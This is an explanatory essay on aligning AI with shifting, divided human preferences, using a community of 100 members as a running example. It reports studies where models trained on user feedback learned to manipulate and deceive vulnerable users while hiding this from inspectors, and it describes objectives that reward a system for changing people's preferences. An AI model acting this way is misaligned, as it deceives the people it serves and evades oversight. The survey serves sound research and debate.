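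Which group the system would convert depends on the assumption that members of both groups are equally hard to convert. If members of the stability group were more than about 1.2 times as hard to convert, because of their attachment to the existing rules, converting the change group would be easier. The choice also depends on what the system controls. If the rules will stay the same whatever the system does, it can raise satisfaction only by making the 55 content with S. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses this kind of change, in which people adapt their preferences to what is available to them, even in oppressive conditions.

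An incentive matters only if training leads a system to act on it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated user feedback, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. In the community of 100, that would be two people, and an inspector who read a few conversations at random would probably miss them. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour but doesn't measure how common it is in products.

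### A model of changing preferences

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a single reward function that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model has the usual parts: states of the world, actions, and probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. It adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges events. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world. The system's score over H steps is then

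score = r_θ(step 1) + r_θ(step 2) + … + r_θ(step H)

and the designers have to decide which θ judges each step.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially gives this a reward of −100, but once converted, he gives each further exposure +100. If each exposure is scored by the preferences Bob has at the time, three exposures earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than leaving him alone would earn. Bob would now want the system never to show him such material, but after converting he would want it always to do so. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best by all the preferences the person could come to have.

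In their definition, a system influences Bob if his cognitive states develop differently, or with different probabilities, than they would have if the system had taken no action. A scoring rule creates an incentive for influence if every best course of action under that rule has this effect.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the θ that counts.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
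|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's preferences at that step | Rewards early changes that make later steps score higher |
| Final | The person's preferences at the end | Ignores what the person wanted before the change |
| Initial | The person's preferences at the start | Holds people to preferences they may have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
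| Constrained real-time | Current ones, with a ban on altering how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

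Several of the objectives that permit influence resemble those of existing systems. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time roughly follows the real-time objective, since people click on what they want at that moment. RLHF is closer to the final objective because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives. If converting the stability group took three years, S would stay in force during that time and score 450 a year. R would then score 1,000 a year, compared with 555 for G. A system that plans three years ahead would introduce G, because G would earn 1,665 points and the campaign only 1,350. A system that plans four years ahead would run the campaign, because it would earn 2,350 points and G only 2,220. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for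 the real-time objective, in a simple class of cases where the change is permanent. If people give higher average rewards after the change than the system could ever earn without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Short horizons also cause problems. A system that optimizes only one step ahead is rewarded for showing clickbait, which attracts attention immediately but later erodes users' trust in the service. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

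Under the initial objective, the system gains nothing by making people easier to please, but it ignores changes that people make for good reasons. If 20 members of the stability group came to support R after seeing it work elsewhere, R would be worth 750 points by current preferences and G only 575. A system that scored everything by the original preferences would still choose G. The initial objective can also reward the system for influencing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life of a poet would make him averse to being one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

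Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow only influence that is clearly beneficial. A policy passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. In the community, doing nothing leaves S in place, so ParetoUD gives the stability group the same veto over R and G that it has in bargaining when S is the default.

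The examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would in practice. They are also set up so that the designers already know people's preferences and how they change. Carroll and colleagues reply that this strengthens their conclusion, because even perfect knowledge would not show which preferences should count. That seems right, although a developer with good data could still find that some of the eight objectives rarely fail in a particular application.

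### Which changes are legitimate

Most people would object to what happens to Bob. The same numbers could also describe a patient who dreads exercise therapy and is later glad that a persistent assistant talked her into it. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can reverse our judgment without changing the mathematics, so the formal model alone may not identify the right objective.

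One possible test is whether the change leaves people better informed. A member who supports S because she believes R would double the membership fee may change her mind when she learns that it wouldn't. A system could try to serve the preferences that people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this only a partial solution, because people also go through what it calls genuine value change. They take up a new way of life, practise an art until they love it, or drift, and their new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. After three years under G, a member of the stability group might grow fond of the new customs. She hasn't corrected a mistake, so the test doesn't settle whether the system should use her old scores or her new ones.

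Asking for her approval doesn't settle the matter either. She may refuse beforehand a change she would later be grateful for, and her approval afterwards proves little, since Bob approves of his conversion too.

How the change came about therefore matters. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that people's preferences should develop in ways that are coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and that leave people better able to act when they are uncertain. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* appeals to the ideal of a good assistant, who lets a person's values grow, or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. When a choice is hard, such an assistant helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't claim to know which option is best. Both proposals leave open exactly where persuasion becomes manipulation, and the second leaves it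 to society to set the standards for assistants.

These standards cover how a system treats each person, which is not enough for a divided community. A system could give each of the 45 an accurate and welcome account of the case for R, and never mention the case for S to the 55. No member could complain of deception, but the system would still have favoured one side. To represent both groups, it would have to put the same effort into presenting each side's case to the other. Equal effort is a better standard than equal effect because the evidence may favour one side, and a system that had to persuade equal numbers each way would sometimes have to weaken the better case.

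### How much AI systems can persuade

The incentive matters more if AI systems are good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table gives the average shift compared with that group.

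| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours on paid time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The coaching made no statistically significant difference to their persuasiveness. (The last row estimates AI's effect separately for each study. On that basis, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching.)

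The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also largely unable to detect inaccuracy, since their sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. A member of the stability group could therefore wrongly believe that such a conversation had left her well informed.

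Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. If the same share of the stability group changed sides, support for R would rise from 55 to about 77 votes, more than a two-thirds rule requires. But five to ten months later, the AI system's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A vote held on the day of the conversations could approve a reform that the same members would reject the following year.

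The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

In an earlier and larger study of what makes AI persuasive, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.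 In the British study, however, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The benefit of conversation may depend on how much information it adds.

Training increased persuasion more than tailoring messages to each person did. The British study trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would change a person's opinion, then had the language model write at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9. A developer can therefore build an effective persuader without a leading model or detailed data on each member. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month later, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained.

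*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (December 2025), studied real election campaigns. In the United States, chatbots that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris shifted opinion by up to about four points in conversations of around six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The website Brewminate reports average shifts of about ten points in Canada and Poland, and of 10 to 14 points on the legalisation of psychedelics. Opinions on a single policy may be easier to move than a choice between two famous candidates. If so, a dispute over one community's rules would be closer to the psychedelics result. About a third of the effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*.

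In these persuasion studies, researchers told the AI which position to argue for. The results show what a system can do under such instructions, not that any company's chatbot steers its users on purpose. Nature Asia notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in real politics. Volunteers in the 2026 experiments spent a median of 14 minutes on a conversation, which few voters would do unpaid. None of the studies followed a whole society, in which people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots. They also leave open whether the effects of daily conversations would accumulate or fade over several years.

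### Influence without an instruction to persuade

A writing assistant can affect its users' views while they are trying to do something else. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The slant was deliberate here too, but the participants were writing rather than debating.

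Models on the market also have slants that perhaps nobody chose. *IssueBench* (2025) measures these slants with about 2.5 million realistic requests for writing help, built from 212 political issues and 3,916 templates drawn from real conversations. It finds consistent leanings and argues that they could plausibly sway public opinion, but it does not measure the effect on readers. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closer to doing so, and reports that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI system become more biased themselves.

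Together, these studies make unintended influence a more immediate concern for the community than a deliberate campaign. If the system drafts members' letters and summarises their meetings, a slight bias towards the language of reform could reach all 100 members every week. The experiments measured only short-term effects on individuals, so it is unknown whether such a bias would change a vote.

### Why a ban on influence fails

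The obvious remedy is to forbid the system from influencing anyone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective does this, but in most of their examples it only allows the system to do nothing.

A system can also affect what people come to want by doing nothing. Members who rely on it for news about the reform may stop looking elsewhere. If it then withholds a report that a similar reform failed, some members who would have opposed R had they never used the system will support it. Carroll and colleagues' definition does not count this silence as influence, because it measures influence relative to inaction. The definition works well only where a system that says nothing today has the same effect as one that never existed. Stray's objection that a chatbot that never changes anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments applies here too.

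A system risks changing people's preferences even by asking about them. *Constructive Alignment* cites the finding that more people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are identical. Similarly, the system has to choose some wording for its questions, and a question about "keeping our rules" may draw different answers from one about "refusing reform".

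Developers could also leave the system's influence on people out of their models, but the system would still affect people and nobody would measure the effect. Carroll and colleagues compare this to trying to make an algorithm fair by hiding people's race or sex from it, which fails for the same reason as Ted's hiring software in the first section.

A more realistic aim is to limit the kinds of influence people object to and measure the rest. The community could let a randomly chosen half of its members use the system for a year, then compare their views with those of the other half. With 50 people in each half, a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. A service with a million users could detect a shift well under one point. Even then, the comparison would understate the system's influence, because users talk to non-users and some of the influence would reach both halves.

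## How one outcome can become permanent

Value lock-in occurs when one set of values becomes so fixed that later generations cannot revise it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) add that alternative views become rare or vanish in the process. Nobody has lost anything if the community of 100 keeps the present rules (S) for fifty years because its members still prefer them. But any of the three options could become locked in, including the gradual reform (G).

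AI systems could help make one outcome permanent in three ways. Developers may train a system on one set of values and never update it. People may learn a belief from models that learned it from people, which reinforces the belief. Or many different systems may give the same answers, which leaves people few alternatives to compare.

### A target fixed at training time

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, an early meeting on AI, had succeeded in building an AI system. If they had aligned it to the values of their time and people had used it as widely as they now use language models, it would have held everyone to a moral consensus that many now find repressive.

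A smaller version could happen in the community. Suppose the system keeps using the scores from the running example for ten years, while 15 members of the change group come to prefer S. The split is now 40 to 60, so S is worth 600 points, G 540 and full reform (R) 400. The system still chooses G, because G was best when it learned the scores. If opinion had moved towards reform instead, the old scores would have kept the system from choosing R.

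People can correct this as long as they can retrain or replace the system. Freedman worries that they will put it off, because collecting preferences on a large scale and training a leading model are both expensive.

### A loop between people and models

Suppose the members disagree about how much R would raise the membership fee. Each month, every member gathers a little evidence and asks a chatbot, which bases its estimate on what all the members believe. When the chatbot agrees with a member, she treats its answer as independent support, although it partly reflects her own opinion. She grows more confident, and the chatbot's next estimate reflects her increased confidence, so the same evidence is counted again.

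Qiu and colleagues describe this with a model of one AI and N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Each round trip multiplies the influence of old evidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the influence of the earliest evidence grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates steadily. Early errors then outweigh later evidence, and everyone becomes confident of a false value.

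With 100 members and one chatbot, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. At 0.2 each, old evidence counts four times as much after every round trip, and at 0.05 each, it counts a quarter as much. A larger population doesn't necessarily cross the threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more opinions.

The model assumes that people never talk to one another and never realise that the AI has learned from them. It also leaves out fact-checking and knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge could pull beliefs back towards the truth. Because the model deals with a quantity that has a true value, it applies to the dispute about the fee but not to a member's attachment to the old rules.

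To study less factual opinions, the researchers ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority saw everyone's views and announced a summary. The people then updated their own views, trusting the authority as much as the researchers had told them to. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum, and another model placed each view on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group's views converged near 0.1 or 0.9. For example, the average view on the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg rose from about 0.5 to 0.9.

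These results show that the loop can work through ordinary language. But the same model was used for every role, so its own biases may explain some of the convergence, and the simulated people received no new evidence that could have changed their minds.

The researchers then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the variety of those about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts.

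When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They say they do not know why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised experiments. The data also record what people wrote to a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. For example, someone who asks for help with a tax form every week will send similar messages without her values having narrowed.

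### How similar different models' answers are

People could escape the loop by consulting several models, but only if the models differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They converted the answers into numbers that represent meaning and compared them. Among the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a social media page.

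Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers are less striking than they look. Two answers to the same request typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. A score of 0.8 looks much higher when compared with answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Still, ordinary pairs of answers in Jiang and colleagues' data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas, so the baseline for same-request answers does not explain all of the similarity.

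Nobody knows whether people would answer these requests with more variety, and people have long used the river as a metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked models for single words instead of using similarity scores. When 105 models named a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, models' answers were more concentrated than people's. Most of the categories are everyday things such as tools and vegetables, so the results may not carry over to political or moral questions. For "virtue", the most common answer was "honesty", which made up only 23% of answers.

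It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers picked out in 120 web documents. Two models from 2024 agreed with each other slightly more than two readers did (0.056 against 0.041), and two models from 2026 agreed much more (0.178). *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers on 25 measures of content and style. From 2024 to 2026, each model's own answers became more alike, but different models moved further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. The broad meaning of different models' answers still converged. The two papers' findings are compatible, because models can agree more about what matters in a text while their wording and layout differ more.

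For the community, similar content matters more than similar wording. If a member asks three chatbots about the reform and all of them recommend G, she may count their agreement as three separate opinions, even though the chatbots have mostly learned from the same sources. This would repeat the double counting in the loop. Zhang and colleagues found a lean towards social change across 21 models, which would make the problem worse for the stability group.

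Uniform answers remove one way of noticing a mistake, but they don't make an outcome permanent by themselves, since new versions of the models could all answer differently. Asking for variety helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts such as a request to avoid the obvious metaphor made answers more varied by their numerical measures but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

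### Updating the system as values move

Freedman proposes a cheaper way to keep a system up to date, called Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment. It has three stages.

1. Developers learn a small set of basic reward functions and each person's weights on them, as *LoRe* does.
2. For every decision, a language model drafts a range of options. A jury of personal reward models, each standing for one person, ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
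3. From time to time, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. The basic functions stay fixed, and developers only calculate weights for the new people, who then join the pool of possible jurors.

The main voting rule is instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each voter's next remaining choice. Adding near-copies of an option doesn't change the result.

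Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. For the basic functions, she used six moral concerns from a psychology questionnaire (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) instead of learning the functions from data. She set by hand how much people in each century cared about each concern. Juries of 30 then chose among ten answers to each of three questions, on women's rights, marriage and witchcraft.

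In seven of nine cases, a jury from a single century picked the same answer under all four voting rules. A jury drawn equally from the three centuries did so on only one question of three. Asked whether women should have the same rights as men, the mixed jury usually said no under instant runoff, on religious grounds. Under Borda's rule it usually chose to give the vote to women who had worked in the war. So when a jury is deeply divided, whoever chooses the voting rule may also determine the answer. The experiment can't show that the method tracks real moral change, because the simulated values were assumptions.

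Old jurors would eventually outnumber new ones, so Freedman suggests keeping only those who joined in the last ω rounds. If the population's values move by at most δ per round, the error from outdated jurors is at most

(ω − 1) × δ / 2

because the jurors are on average (ω − 1)/2 rounds old. A shorter window reduces this error but leaves a smaller jury, which may represent the population badly by chance.

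The length of the window also affects the two groups differently. Suppose the community surveys a new sample every year and keeps jurors for three years. If support for R rises from 44% to 50% and then to 56%, support on the jury averages 50%, a tie, although a majority now wants R. If support reaches 62% the year after, the jury's average rises to 56% and R wins, but the change group has waited a year longer than necessary. If a campaign instead lifts support from 44% to 56% for one year only, support on the jury never exceeds 48%, and the stability group avoids a reform that most members would soon regret.

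Whatever window is used, the basic functions, like those in *LoRe*, cannot represent a concern that nobody had at the start, and updating never adds a function that could. Freedman's formula doesn't count this error, because it measures only the part of people's values that the fixed functions can express.

Frequent updating also strengthens the loop. If the system had talked ten members into supporting R, the next jury would include people like them, and the system would treat its own influence as a change in society. The formula applies equally whether people changed their minds or new people moved in, whatever the reason. The community could reduce the risk by recruiting some jurors from members who don't use the system.

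### Taking turns

A system that can't satisfy both groups with one decision may be able to do so over many. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) call this temporal pluralism. They adapt it from *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023), which uses the example of sharing 24 doughnuts among three children. A system that hands them out one at a time has to remember who got the earlier ones, because the doughnuts left in the box don't show whose turn it is.

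Suppose the community makes ten decisions, each on whether to change one minor rule, and the winning group gets 1 point each time. In one of their examples, Klassen and colleagues score a sequence by multiplying everyone's running totals at chosen moments. The table applies this method to one member of each group.

| Order of wins | Checked after every decision | Checked after every second decision | Checked only at the end |
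|---|---|---|---|
| The groups alternate | 0 | 14,400 | 25 |
| Change group wins the first five, stability group the last five | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. Both sequences are equally fair if we check only at the end, since each group finishes with five wins. Alternation is fairer when we check after every second decision, because in the other sequence the stability group still has no wins after two, or even four, decisions. Checking after every decision is too strict here, since one group always loses the first one. Klassen and colleagues offer these checks as ways to evaluate a system and report no experiments.

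Counting wins can still mislead when one side wants change. A reform usually stays in place, while a decision to keep a rule may last only until someone proposes the reform again. Suppose the community reviews 16 old rules and each group wins half the decisions, so eight rules survive. If the community keeps reviewing the survivors and the groups keep splitting the decisions evenly, only one old rule is left after four rounds, even though both groups have won equally often. The group that wants stability would need a guarantee that the rules it saves will stay in place for some years, or the right to use its turns to bring old rules back.

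Taking turns also can't settle a single large decision. The change group is unlikely to give up R in return for a few minor rules, and the two groups may disagree about which decisions are minor.

### Devices that both groups can accept

The change group benefits from constant updating while opinion is moving toward its view, and the stability group benefits from fixed commitments while S is in force. If R passed, their interests would reverse. Neither group knows which side it will be on in twenty years, so both have some reason to accept arrangements that would work for them on either side.

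A sunset clause sets a date on which a rule lapses unless people renew it. The change group gets its reform sooner, and the stability group gets the old rules back without winning a vote. Earlier, the stability group feared a 60% chance that G would slide into R, which cut the value it placed on G from 5 to 2. If a sunset clause reduced that chance to 10%, G would be worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 to the stability group and 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4 to the change group. That makes G a safer compromise, but a stability group that can veto any change would still prefer S, which it values at 10.

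The renewal rule determines how much protection the clause gives. If renewal needs 51 votes, the change group can renew the reform alone, but if it needs 56, at least one member of the other group must agree. Renewal can also become a habit. The US Congress put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act in 2001 and made most of those parts permanent in 2006.

A veto point is a stage at which a person or body can stop a decision. The stability group gains the most from one while S is in force, and an unlimited veto could lock in S. The change group may accept a veto that only delays. The British House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills from the House of Commons by about a year but cannot block them. In the community, a one-year delay would give short-lived enthusiasm time to fade, as the effects of AI persuasion mostly faded within five to ten months. A lasting majority would still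 get its way, and the same delay would later protect R from a hasty repeal.

A reversible trial introduces a reform for a limited time and lets people judge it from experience. For seven months in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city, then stopped and held a referendum. A narrow majority in the city voted for the charge, and it returned the following year. Opinion had become more favourable during the trial. Supporters could say that people had learned from the trial, while opponents could say that they had got used to the charge. The community can't avoid that ambiguity, but before the trial it can record the members' scores and agree on what would count as failure.

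A trial must also be reversible in practice. If the community sells its meeting hall or loses the only people who know how the old rules worked, a vote to return to S may achieve little. An AI system that runs the trial could make returning harder still if members forget how to manage without it. Someone who values the old customs for their own sake may object even to a reversible trial, because a tradition may not be the same after an interruption.

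### When a reform cannot be undone

Suppose R is irreversible, and there is a 30% chance that after a year's experience 20 members of the change group will come to prefer S. R would then be worth 350 points a year and S 650. Over ten years, a permanent R has an expected total of

550 + 9 × (0.7 × 550 + 0.3 × 350) = 4,960

If the members could go back to S after the first year, the total would be

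550 + 9 × (0.7 × 550 + 0.3 × 650) = 5,770

The 810-point difference is what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to decide again once people know more. It is a reason to prefer a reversible version of the reform or to try R on a small scale first. It is a weaker reason to wait, because each year under S yields 100 fewer points than a year under R, and the members may learn nothing about living under R while they wait.

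A ban on all irreversible steps would also unfairly favour the stability group, since inaction can be irreversible too. In a dispute over a flood barrier, for example, a community that waited for certainty could lose its village. Members who spend their last years under rules they value at 0 can't get those years back either. The system should therefore compare what the community could still correct after a mistaken reform with what it could still correct after a mistaken delay.

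If R really is the harder mistake to repair, the community could require two votes some years apart. Similarly, Sweden's parliament normally has to pass the same constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. This rule lets the change group win with a simple majority if its support lasts, and protects the stability group from a short-lived majority.

Even if all 100 members agreed, their agreement would leave out the people who join later and have to live with the result. Klassen and colleagues mention that economists have studied how to weigh the welfare of different generations. Any formula for doing this still needs scores for people who have not given any, and a jury can be refitted to those people's values only once they exist.

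## Whether an AI system should settle the disagreement at all

The community of 100 could give its AI system a smaller job than choosing among full reform (R), gradual reform (G) and the present rules (S). The system could predict what members would want after long reflection, arrange deals between the two groups, or only count the votes. Researchers disagree about which job is right, largely because they disagree about how much of the conflict would remain if everyone were wiser and better informed.

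### Acting on what people would want on reflection

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without giving him what he wants. The paper proposes that an extremely powerful AI should predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had spent longer developing together. The AI would then act on the predicted wishes that people shared.

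The argument has three premises. Many conflicts come from ignorance, hasty thinking or impulses that people themselves reject. A wish that people would keep after correcting these faults has more authority than one they would drop. And a capable enough AI could predict which wishes people would keep.

The proposal makes the system cautious about acting on its predictions. A prediction counts for less if it could easily have come out differently, if the person's wishes contradict each other, or if the person would struggle to understand it today. The system also weighs how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people share it. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. The system needs more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them out of one. If the predictions become too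 chaotic, it leaves the question open, calls a programmer or shuts down.

Defenders add that the design does not depend on disagreement fading. Yudkowsky expects people to agree on a good deal after reflection, but the system should do reasonably well even if they agree on little. In a statement reproduced in the entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* on the online forum LessWrong, he explains that "coherent" describes the part of people's wishes that the system may act on. Where reflection could lead to several different conclusions, the system should keep acceptable options open and let people decide.

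The effect on the community depends on why its members disagree. Suppose 30 of the 45 members of the stability group oppose R only because they wrongly believe it would double the membership fee. If they knew the facts, 85 members would support R, and the system might introduce it unless the other 15 had strong and settled objections. Now suppose everyone already has the facts right, and the 45 want to keep rules they care about. The members' wishes then don't cohere, so the system leaves S in force. The stability group gets its 10 because the system is slow to act, even though its members are no wiser than the others.

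While writing, Yudkowsky came to doubt that his rules about agreement belonged in the system's starting design. He worried that they would make large improvements too hard, and that people could hardly abolish a duty to compromise if they first had to compromise about abolishing it.

Reflection might also increase disagreement. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that people agree today partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both support a cure for malaria. With much more powerful technology, the first might choose constant bliss with hardly any desires left, and the second would see little value in that.

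Some present agreement also reflects pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot can end up at most 20 metres apart if each walks 10 metres, but up to 200 miles apart if each walks 100 miles. After enough reflection, the community's two groups might likewise become five.

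Yudkowsky's design can handle this, because the system would find less agreement and so do less. But it would then contribute nothing to the dispute the community wanted help with. Members would also find its predictions hard to check, especially those furthest from what they now say.

Yudkowsky recommends a stricter rule for dealings between people. Nobody should claim to act on a friend's deeper wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that answer. He thinks an AI far more capable than people would call for different precautions. The community has no such AI, so the rule for friends suits it better. The system should tell the 30 members the truth about the fee and let them vote again.

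### Trading across the disagreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a near-best future is partial moral agreement combined with trade, though only under the right conditions. They don't think success is likely. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1% of what it could be, and these arguments raised his estimate only to 5–10%.

The case for trade is that both sides gain and neither has to admit that it was wrong. In the earlier deal over outsiders and weekly meetings, for example, each group won the issue it cared about more. Trade works only if each side has something the other wants and both keep their promises.

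Such a trade could matter well beyond one community's rules, because people also divide between stability and change over humanity's future. A comment in the online *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who think a great future must differ radically from humanity today. It suggests the two sides might be able to make a deal.

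In the community, the system would act as a broker. While S is the default, the change group could offer the stability group something in return for accepting G, such as money, work or a concession on another rule. The table shows how much each move would leave to share, assuming people can exchange points at equal value.

| Default | Proposed move | Total gain of those who want it | Total loss of the others | Left to share |
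|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | To G | 330 | 225 | 105 |
| S | To R | 550 | 450 | 100 |
| R | To G | 225 | 220 | 5 |
| R | To S | 450 | 550 | −100 |

If S is the default, each member of the change group would have to give up at least 4.1 points' worth of something to get G, and would still benefit if they gave up less than 6. If R were the default, the stability group would have to give up almost everything it gained from G. Trade can therefore break a deadlock, but the default determines which group has to compensate the other. The 55 members who get nothing from the present rules would have to compensate the 45 who already have what they want, and the 55 may have nothing to offer. Some of the 45 may also refuse any offer, for example because they want to keep an old custom for its own sake.

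Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose the change group says it will stop paying fees until the rules break down, an outcome worth 2 to everyone. The stability group would then accept G without compensation, because 5 is better than 2. The threat is believable, since the change group also prefers 2 to its present 0. A more ruthless group might threaten to burn down the meeting hall, which would hurt everyone, to extract a payment. If such threats work, people can end up worse off than if nobody could make deals.

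Legal systems deal with this by enforcing agreements people make freely and cancelling those they make under duress. A broker could likewise refuse to pass on threats, but it would need a rule that separates extortion from a legitimate strike, and the two groups would probably disagree about whether the refusal to pay fees is extortion.

### Following the standards of a role

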